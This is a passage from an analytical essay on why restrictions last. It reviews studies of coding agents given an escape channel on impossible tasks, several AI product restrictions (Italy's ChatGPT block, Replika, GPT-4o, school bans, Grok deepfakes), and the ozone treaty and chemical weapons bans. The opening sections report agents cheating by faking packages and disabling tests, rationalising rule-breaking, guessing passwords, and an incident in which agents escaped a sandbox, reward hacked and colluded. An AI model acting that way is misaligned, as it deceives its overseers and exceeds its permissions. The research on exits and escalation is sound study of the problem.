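An exit may have no effect if the agent doesn't recognise that it is cheating. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, reused Gomez's policy and channel on a different impossible task. The agent had to set up software that needed a package it couldn't legitimately obtain, so it could pass the tests only by cheating, usually by writing a fake version of the package. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in cheating.

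| What the agent had | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 |
| Channel only | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy only | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy and the channel | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also banned fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also banned fake packages, and the channel | 2 | 0 |

When agents had only the channel, neither model used it. Gomez's policy had eliminated Luna's cheating on the contest problems, but on its own it had no effect here, probably because it listed hardcoded answers and altered tests but not replacement packages. Even with a precise rule, an agent could find an excuse. In an earlier test, a Qwen agent recalled the ban on fake packages but wrote one anyway, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

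The last two rows are the best evidence in Matter's experiment that the exit itself helps. With the precise rule already in place, adding the channel and an instruction to use it reduced Qwen's cheating from 14 runs to 2. When a similar project had an honest solution, agents still set it up correctly every time. The experiment included only two impossible tasks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others.

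A strict rule can also stop an agent from cheating but leave it working on a task it can't finish. When Matter put a direct ban on cheating in the instructions but gave no channel for reporting failure, Qwen cheated in only 3 of 16 runs and kept trying in the other 13 until it reached the 60-step limit. After Matter added a channel that ended the run once the agent sent a report, Qwen never cheated and reported failure in 15 of 16 runs.

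Pressure to succeed could cancel out both measures. Repo2Run, an existing set-up agent, still cheated in 13 of 16 runs when it had the ban and a working channel. Its instructions repeatedly told it to get the tests to pass. Matter replaced them with shorter instructions that put less emphasis on passing, and the cheating stopped. The new instructions lowered V in the inequality, which neither the ban nor the channel had done.

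Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, found a similar need for explicit instructions. They tested agents on 144 simulated tasks, many involving money, medical records or home security, in which the user's request left out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a house. Telling agents that they could quit raised the average safety score of 12 models by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40. No condition gave agents the safety instructions without the option to quit, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the instructions alone.

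Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average, but some losses were larger. GPT-4o's score fell by about a quarter, from 1.16 to 0.85, when it had instructions on when to quit. An agent that quits too readily is less useful to honest users, much like a filter with many false positives.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on a much larger scale. The study took 102 software repairs that agents could normally attempt and introduced obstacles, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. Some obstacles needed outside help, while others disappeared if the agent tried again. The study covered more than 19,000 runs across eight models.

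When an obstacle needed outside help, agents had seen enough evidence to tell after about eight steps on average. Yet without an escalation tool, they used up all 80 steps in 34.0% of these runs. In 3.89% of these runs, they attempted something unsafe after seeing that evidence, such as guessing a password or disabling a test.

Adding an escalation tool, with instructions to use it for persistent obstacles, reduced these figures to 6.7% and 0.68%. Success on repairs without obstacles did not change significantly. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so the improvement came from making the exit clearer.

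The share of Gemini 3.5 Flash's blocked runs with an unsafe attempt fell from 18.0% to about 4%. The channel alone had not reduced the model's cheating on Gomez's problems, but evidently not because the model avoids exits in general. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only about a fifth of its blocked runs.

In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up too soon, asking for help with a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

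How much value an exit retains also depends on whether someone acts on the report. In another test, Chen and colleagues had a program remove the obstacle as soon as Qwen3-Coder 30B submitted a help request, then let the model continue. They compared its normal set-up with one that added a reminder to review its options once the evidence showed it was stuck. The reminder raised the share of blocked runs with an accepted help request from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. A developer whose staff never read the reports would get the safety benefit but not the extra repairs.

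### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for solutions to their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. The others were reward hacking, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals.

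The main evidence that agents lacked a permitted way out is that the tasks they discussed were mostly ones no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 tasks were 22% of the evaluation's 898, but 93% of those that agents mentioned on a message board they had improvised. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

This fits the experiments, but it doesn't show that an exit would have prevented the intrusion. Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join in, so stopping was possible without a special tool. Most agents had also already got the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it. Gomez suggests a report to a human could have corrected this belief, though only if somebody had read it in time.

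OpenAI also had not applied the instructions and controls it uses in its public products, or monitored the agents' reasoning, during these evaluations. In a later test, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI did not test an escalation channel separately, so it is unclear how much the lack of one contributed to the incident.

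OpenAI has since expanded its use of training rewards for agents that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. This goes further than offering an exit because it changes what the agent tends to pursue. It also means the grader must know which tasks are broken, or training could teach agents to abandon tasks that are merely hard. No model had solved those 198 tasks, but that did not prove they were impossible.

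## AI restrictions that left users without a substitute

Nearly every restriction described so far left people with some alternative, such as a partial answer, a weaker model or a way to report a broken task. If restrictions last because near-substitutes are available, those that offer nothing should usually fail. Several of the best-known restrictions on AI took away something people were already using and left them with a poor alternative or none.

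### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and opened an investigation, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Programmers still had a fairly close substitute in GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. People who used ChatGPT for letters, translation or homework had fewer alternatives, because rivals such as Anthropic's Claude had launched only weeks earlier.

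Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers' output. They compared the public activity of about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after the block. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance that a user in Italy published a new software release on a given day fell by about half over the first two working days, from a base of about 2.4%, and then recovered. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

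The same economists later replaced this analysis with a larger one that reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users and found no detectable change in Italian programmers' overall output. Programmers with newer accounts, whom the economists treat as less experienced, became slightly more productive, perhaps because beginners had been slow to notice mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Italian programmers were about a third less likely to close a reported problem on a given day, but the evidence for this is weaker after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the block.

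These estimates measure different things, but together they suggest that the block hurt programmers only slightly, or for only a few days. Italians still looked for ways round it. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale of 0 to 100. The increase shrank over the working week, averaging 21 points. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

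Nobody knows how many of these people reached ChatGPT. Searches may have declined because people had found a VPN or lost interest, and many employers forbid such tools on work devices. A programmer whose output didn't suffer could still want ChatGPT back, so measured output is a poor guide to V in the first section's inequality.

Service returned in late April, after about four weeks. By then OpenAI had published more about how it used personal data, given people in Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training, and added an age check for Italian users. The authority had therefore won concessions, even though the block didn't last. When a regulator blocks a product until the company complies, the lack of a substitute may even help the regulator, because angry customers add to the pressure on the company.

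### Replika's erotic roleplay

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion with a customizable appearance and personality. Paying subscribers could have sexual conversations with it. In February 2023 the company removed this feature worldwide and strengthened its age checks. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), companions that had previously joined in such conversations now replied "let's change the subject".

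The company had good reason to act. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed complaints from users who described uninvited sexual advances by their companions. Some reported that the companion often carried on after a user had disclosed being a minor. When the company removed sexual messages, users who had never wanted them lost nothing.

Subscribers who did want them could still talk to their companion about anything else, since the update had removed only one feature. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* proposes that these users lost much more, because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. It calls this "identity discontinuity" and compares the reaction to mourning. If this is right, we can't estimate a product's remaining value from a list of its remaining features, because removing one part of a relationship may ruin the rest for someone who values it.

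Within two months the company gave way and restored the feature for people who had joined before the change, many of whom had paid for it. It kept the restriction for newcomers, who had never had the feature, although both groups had the same substitute.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is only loosely a restriction, since companies also retire old models for commercial reasons. But it had safety benefits, because clinicians in OpenAI's tests had judged GPT-4o's replies to people in distress to be worse than a newer model's. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

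In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o without notice. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and does not appear to have brought it back.

Many of the protesters weren't asking for the greater capability that normally makes a newer model an excellent substitute for an older one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts and found that 27% expressed some kind of attachment, such as companionship. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to "a friend of my heart". To someone who wants a particular companion, a more capable one has little of the same value.

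Users described GPT-5 as cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* disputes that the newer models were less empathetic. Even if a clinical assessment finds two models equally empathetic, a user who has spent months with one may not accept the other. A developer that relies on such assessments could therefore badly overestimate how good its substitute is.

Besides the users who were attached to GPT-4o, some had built their work around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected to losing the choice of model, a complaint that returned when ChatGPT began routing sensitive conversations automatically. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and placed nearly a tenth under user rights and governance. OpenAI could have addressed some of these objections with more warning and a longer transition, without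 making GPT-5 any more like GPT-4o.

OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o may have succeeded partly because users had six more months to move their work and OpenAI announced the end in advance. Those with only a mild preference for the model had probably stopped using it by then, which would have left fewer customers to lose. OpenAI also held the only copies, unlike Stability AI with Stable Diffusion, so users still attached to GPT-4o had to accept a newer model or leave.

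### School bans in 2023 and 2026

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT from its schools in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. Districts including Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland did the same. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that this ended quickly. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy.

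Students had no approved chatbot to help with essays, but they could easily get round the ban by using a phone or a computer at home. The ban therefore did little to stop AI-written homework, while it prevented teachers from using ChatGPT with a class. This gave officials a reason to drop the ban, though nobody has shown that they dropped it for that reason.

Both districts restricted AI again in September 2026. New York's rule is a one-year pause for students up to eighth grade, about 600,000 children or two-thirds of its students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High school students may use AI in limited ways, such as learning about the technology. The rule also exempts tools for students with disabilities and those learning English.

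Los Angeles went further in one respect by restricting students of every age. Software now blocks all generative AI tools on the district's student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The restriction covers the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). The district had tried to provide an approved alternative, an AI platform called Ed launched in March 2024, but it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

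Students can still get around the rules by using chatbots on their own devices and accounts, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. If easy evasion alone decided whether a ban lasts, the new bans should end as the old ones did.

The politics have changed, however. Parent groups in New York campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*. Teachers in New York may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. So the adults who could press the city to end the ban either still get much of the value of AI or never wanted it in classrooms. Students bear most of the loss but have little say. Whether a restriction lasts may therefore depend more on whether the people who can overturn it have a substitute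 than on whether the people who must follow it do.

It is too early to say whether these bans will last. By early December 2026, New York's ban had been in place for only about three months, less than the four and a half months between the city's first ban and its change of policy. A better test will come in 2027, when officials have to decide whether to renew the current ban.

### Sexualised images of real people made with Grok

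In December 2025 xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images. People can call on Grok in public conversations on the social network X, so they could reply to somebody's photograph and ask for a version with fewer clothes. Some of the photographs were of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

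A picture of an invented adult might satisfy someone who wants erotic images in general, but not someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or see a particular celebrity undressed. That person wants the violation itself, so they have no substitute (s is zero).

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop users from putting real people into revealing clothing. X was under pressure from regulators at the time. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that month and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation early in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires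 very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

After the restrictions, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Roughly 50,000 of these included a generated image that they could still retrieve. They used an AI model to flag likely abuse, and one person checked every flagged conversation. In 1,526 of the roughly 50,000 conversations, or 3.05%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it. Excluding 57 requests from users who said they were the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

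About 60% of the confirmed cases involved a request to make clothing more revealing, the kind of edit X had said it would prevent. Many requests changed one detail at a time, such as the fabric or the pose, so a filter that looked only for explicit words would miss them. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before January, so they can't tell how much the restrictions reduced the abuse. They also saw only public conversations.

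Nine of the 839 users responsible for the abuse accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could probably have reduced the total considerably by suspending a few accounts, at least until those people opened new ones. This concentration suggests weak enforcement as well as strong demand.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit content still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the person had not consented. Ofcom was by then deciding whether X had broken the law. Vergnolle writes that the European investigation was also unfinished in early December, while the US government pressed Europe to enforce the act less strictly. X's restriction thus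 formally remains in place, but users widely evade it.

A restriction like this can still reduce harm. Fontana and colleagues explain that a person used to need a suitable tool, a photograph of the target, a private place to make the image and a separate channel to publish it. Grok combined these steps into a single public reply. Blocking such replies makes abusers take the steps separately again, which raises c even though other tools exist.

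Those other tools are popular, however. On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That afternoon, nine of the ten leading "nudification" sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is far too short to judge the ban, but a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that an earlier American law did not suppress activity on three forums where people made such images.

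### Restrictions that lasted without a substitute

The second withdrawal of GPT-4o is the best counterexample among these cases, because the people most attached to the model had nothing comparable and OpenAI's decision apparently still held. Anthropic's ban on extracting its models' private reasoning is similar in that it also offers no substitute. In both cases the company controls the only legitimate source and has its own reasons to keep it closed. Jailbreaks show that this control is not absolute, but it can make a restriction last even if the people it affects never accept it.

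Laws against images of child sexual abuse have also lasted without offering offenders anything in return. Many people break these laws, but there is no serious pressure to repeal them, because the public regards the conduct as abhorrent and no legitimate user or company loses anything of value. Moral norms and criminal penalties explain why the laws survive much better than a substitute could. The same norms did not prevent the abuse on X, where people could use the tool by replying to a post and enforcement was slow.

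Stack Overflow, the largest help forum for programmers, banned AI-generated answers because too few of them were correct. The ban was still in force when Kreitmeir and Raschky described it in June 2024. It leaves members who want to post quick answers without a permitted shortcut, but readers who want an AI answer can ask a chatbot, so a defender of the near-substitute claim could cite this case as support. Kreitmeir and Raschky also cite evidence that ChatGPT drew people away from the forum, so the ban may have lasted while many of the people it once covered left.

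National blocks are hard to classify for a similar reason. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the countries where ChatGPT was unavailable, and in several of them this has lasted much longer than Italy's four weeks. But China has capable chatbots of its own, so its users have a substitute. North Korea's government prevents most people from using the internet, a form of enforcement that few democracies would accept.

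Some restrictions may also last because people show little interest in something they have never had, even if they would try to recover something they already use. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe two studies of Chinese internet censorship that suggest this. Hobbs and Roberts found that more people began using tools to evade censorship when China suddenly blocked Instagram. Chen and Yang gave Chinese internet users access to such tools and found that access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information. They first had to encourage people to look at it.

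This would fit Replika's decision to restore erotic roleplay only for existing users. For developers and regulators, it would also mean that a restriction in place when a product launches may last with a less attractive substitute than one imposed later would need. Nobody has tested this directly for AI. The restrictions in the Italy, Replika, GPT-4o and Grok cases all took away something people had already used, which would make any restriction unusually hard to sustain.

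### How far famous cases can support a general rule

Famous AI restrictions are a skewed sample, just as famous technology bans are, because most of them became well known when somebody complained.

Uneven reporting can make restrictions without a substitute seem to fail more often than they do. As an example with invented numbers, suppose developers impose 100 such restrictions, of which 80 last and 20 fail. If journalists report on 90% of the failures but only 10% of the restrictions that last, readers will hear of 18 failures and 8 successes. They would conclude that about 69% of such restrictions fail, when the true figure is 20%.

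Searching for counterexamples corrects some of this bias but adds another, because we find only cases that somebody wrote about for other reasons. The cases also differ in more than their substitutes. For example, a national regulator blocked ChatGPT to obtain concessions, while OpenAI retired a product it owned. The cases can refute the strong claim that no restriction lasts without a near-substitute, and they show several ways a restriction can fail without one. But we can't infer from them how often such restrictions last or fail, or whether a better substitute would have changed the result.

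A fairer sample would start with a complete list of rules, including those that never make the news, such as every prohibition in several developers' usage policies on a given date. Researchers could rate the demand for each forbidden use and how well the nearest permitted option substitutes for it. A year later, they could check which rules the developers had kept and how often users had broken them.

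The table separates what users did from whether the rule stayed in force, because several restrictions survived one test and failed the other.

| Restriction | Nearest permitted option | What users did | Whether it stayed in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Copilot for programmers, little for others | Searched for VPNs | Ended after about four weeks, with concessions from OpenAI |
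| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | The same companion without it | Protested and mourned | Reversed for existing users within two months |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-5 | Protested | Reversed for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Newer models | Protested | Apparently yes |
| School bans, 2022–23 | Schoolwork without ChatGPT | Could use their own devices; extent unknown | New York changed course by May 2023, Los Angeles was reconsidering by August |
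| School bans, September 2026 | Schoolwork without AI; limited use in New York's high schools | Can use their own devices; extent unknown | Yes, but only since September |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, January 2026 | None for people who want the harm | Kept making them, in about 3% of public image conversations | Yes, but widely evaded |
| AI-generated answers on Stack Overflow | Writing an answer, or asking a chatbot elsewhere | Many used the forum less | Yes, at least until June 2024 |

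## What the ozone treaty and weapons bans show

The AI restrictions described above are at most about four years old. People who want to know what makes a ban last for decades usually look at older treaties, above all the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The LessWrong post that prompted the question about near-substitutes also included it among its cases. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations body that administers the treaty, reported that 99.5% of these chemicals had been phased out.

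### Why DuPont backed the treaty

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used to cool refrigerators, blow foam, propel sprays and clean circuit boards. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 two chemists hypothesized that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole".

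Few companies made these chemicals. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of 15 manufacturers, and DuPont alone supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1986 DuPont announced that it would support a global limit, a decision that Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) attributes largely to the company's commercial interests.

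By then, CFCs were no longer very profitable. American demand for CFC sprays had collapsed in the 1970s, which left producers with too many factories, and real prices stayed flat for more than a decade. The replacements DuPont had in mind were harder to make, so it would face fewer competitors, and they were projected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Customers would not pay this while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market.

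Most users could afford the change because the coolant was a tiny part of the price of what they were buying. Suppose a $500 refrigerator holds half a kilogram of coolant (both figures are invented). CFCs cost at most about $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, so the coolant would cost less than $1. At ten times that price it would cost just under $9, adding less than 2% to the price of the refrigerator.

DuPont also had a defensive motive. Its officials expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too.

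Two other features of the treaty helped it spread. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban imports of products made with them. From 1990, a Multilateral Fund paid developing countries' extra costs of switching. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. In November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

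In the first section's inequality, the substitutes and the fund reduced (1 − s)V, what a country gave up by complying, while the trade measures raised c, the cost of staying outside. Because the treaty combined all three, we can't tell from its success how much the substitutes contributed on their own.

### What was on sale when governments made their promises

The usual account, that substitutes were ready when governments signed, is true of sprays. Pump sprays and other propellants were already available, and often cheaper, when the United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. But Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) note in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that most of Europe went on using CFC sprays, even though the European sprays sold in America no longer contained CFCs. So a cheap substitute was not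 enough to make European governments adopt the restriction.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning. DuPont said in a 1986 position statement that it had identified several alternatives by 1980, but that neither the market nor regulators had given it a reason to commercialise them. It estimated that doing so would take about five years, including toxicity tests and building new factories. The table shows how the limits and the substitutes developed.

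| Year | Limits on CFCs | State of the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | US bans non-essential CFC sprays | Cheap alternatives on sale |
| 1980–81 | US regulator proposes limits on other uses; industry blocks them | Companies know of candidates but stop research because of the cost |
| 1986 | DuPont supports a global limit | DuPont expects to need about five years |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol requires a 50% cut over about a decade | Recycling and a few substitutes available; cooling mostly needs new chemicals |
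| 1988 | DuPont supports a complete phase-out | On sale for some foam packaging and circuit cleaning; cooling still about five years away |
| 1990 | Members agree to a complete phase-out by 2000 | Patents on substitutes rising fast |

DuPont thus backed limits several years before it could sell replacements for the main remaining uses. It was acting on the expectation of a substitute, which is a weaker condition than the claim's, that a substitute is already available.

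DuPont's decision in March 1988 to stop making CFCs is also hard to explain by substitutes alone. Three weeks earlier, its chairman had said the company did not intend to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. An international scientific panel then reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some populated areas. The substitutes can hardly have improved much in three weeks. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had in effect chosen its direction in 1986 and that the new evidence only sped up the change.

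### Whether the treaty created the substitutes

Dugoua tested the usual account by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate replacements for CFCs. These counts should have risen after the treaty if it gave companies a reason to start developing replacements, but changed little if companies had already done that work.

They did rise, but that might have been because research in general was growing. Dugoua therefore used difference-in-differences, as Danaher and colleagues did for piracy. The comparison group was 28 industrial chemicals from an American list of hazardous air pollutants. These had similar uses and no connection to ozone, and patents mentioning them had followed a similar trend before 1987.

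Before the treaty, each candidate appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, the treaty added about 21 patents a year per candidate, an increase of nearly 400%. The increase in articles was even larger.

This method counted a patent once for each candidate it mentioned, and many mentioned several. In a second analysis, Dugoua counted each patent only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match its earlier trend. This gave an estimated increase of 84 patents a year, or about 135%, which is probably the safer figure.

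The increase in patents after the treaty doesn't seem to come from companies releasing finished inventions that they had kept secret until the treaty created a market. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so if they had been holding back inventions, each would have hurried to file before the others. The monthly counts rose only gradually after September 1987, although DuPont and its rival Allied did file some influential patents within weeks. Of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. Public alarm about the ozone hole doesn't seem to explain the increase either, since patents also rose for substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see.

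The study has some weaknesses. Dugoua took 12 of the 14 molecules from a report published in December 1988, after the signing. If chemists had already dropped less promising candidates by then, relying on the list would exaggerate the growth in research. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that affected the substitutes but not the pollutants, including later amendments and national laws. The scientific findings of 1988 could also have raised patenting by convincing companies that stricter rules were coming.

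Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the substitutes were ready in 1987. The molecules were already known, and chemists had patented some of them in the 1930s, but companies lacked a way to make them cheaply, safety data and equipment that could use them. A defender of the near-substitute claim could say that this was close enough, since everyone knew which kinds of chemicals to investigate.

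Dugoua also uses the findings to revise a theory by the economist Scott Barrett. In Barrett's model, each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefits with all the others, so large agreements form only when cuts are cheap and countries would have made most of them anyway. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about undemanding treaties. Dugoua adds that each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper, because it forces companies to do research.

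For example, suppose a total ban would cost a country 50 and breaking the treaty would cost it 30 (invented figures). The country would break a total ban but comply with a partial ban that cost 10. If the partial ban prompts research that lowers the cost of a total ban to 25, the members can agree on a lasting total ban. Each restriction lasts because complying costs less than breaking the treaty, as the near-substitute claim says, but the total ban costs less only because the partial ban prompted the research.

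Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15% of former uses switched to fluorinated chemicals, the kind of replacement DuPont hoped to sell. Other technologies, better containment of the chemicals, and doing without the product accounted for the rest. Electronics companies, for instance, started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or making them in ways that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC business as a result.

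### Exemptions for uses without a substitute

The treaty's members rarely had to enforce a ban where no substitute existed, because they exempted such uses. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. The country must also have reduced the use as far as it can afford to, and be unable to meet its needs from existing or recycled stocks.

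The ozone treaty allowed exemptions for CFC asthma inhalers. Members eventually required developed countries to have a plan for phasing out CFC inhalers containing salbutamol, a common asthma drug, before receiving further exemptions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The exemptions kept patients supplied while pushing governments towards replacing the inhalers.

After heavy lobbying by American growers, members adopted a looser test for methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. The EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* explains that a use could qualify as "critical" if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and, again, there was no feasible alternative. This let growers delay the ban for years, even for inessential crops. But the exemptions shrank, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed only one for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes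 to treat Canadian strawberry plants. Canada promised not to ask for another in 2026.

Some uses still have no good replacement. In July 2026 delegates were discussing the continued use of halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, in civil aircraft, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

These exemptions partly support the near-substitute claim, since governments evidently thought that bans without a feasible alternative would be too costly or would not last. But they also make the treaty a poor test of the claim. If members exempt uses that lack a substitute, nearly all the remaining restrictions will cover uses that have one, so we can't tell from their survival whether they would have lasted without it.

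### Evasion and harmful substitutes

Cheating continued after substitutes became available. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned worldwide since 2010, were rising again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production and use in China. Legal alternatives had been on sale for years, but some manufacturers evidently still found it worthwhile to break the law. After atmospheric measurements exposed the problem, the Chinese government took action against the violations.

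Some of the substitutes were also harmful. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, so members later agreed to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do little harm to the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, mainly because HFCs were replacing the older chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

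That year the treaty's parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to amend it to cut HFCs by 80–85% over the following decades. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that HFC emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the agreement.

Scientists knew about the problem long before 2016. Maxwell and Briscoe had described one of the leading HFCs as a potent greenhouse gas by 1997. A near-substitute only has to reduce the harm that prompted the restriction, so people may adopt it widely before anyone deals with its other effects. CFCs were themselves introduced as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable coolants.

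### Chemical weapons

Weapons bans are a harder test, because a government that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war. After armies widely used poison gas in the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and keeping them, and provides for inspections. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

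A common explanation is that armies lost little by giving up gas. In a 2020 essay, *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, the historian Bret Devereaux argues that soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, the wind can carry gas the wrong way, and a fast-moving modern army generally does better with high explosives. If this is right, conventional weapons were an excellent near-substitute, and the ban supports the claim.

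The political scientist Richard Price disagrees in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Price points out that states agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use gas shells, before anyone had an effective one. Armies have also adopted many weapons that people at first considered clumsy or dishonourable, so doubts about usefulness don't explain why gas in particular remained taboo. Price attributes the taboo to the history of the norm, which led people to see gas as an uncivilised weapon.

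Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), compares three kinds of warfare that states had tried to limit before the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and gas. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed, but the main powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in Europe. Legro argues that gas did not fit the armed forces' preferred ways of fighting, so most had prepared poorly for it. His explanation is closer to Devereaux's view than to Price's, but it depends on what officers believed about gas, and they may have misjudged how useful it was.

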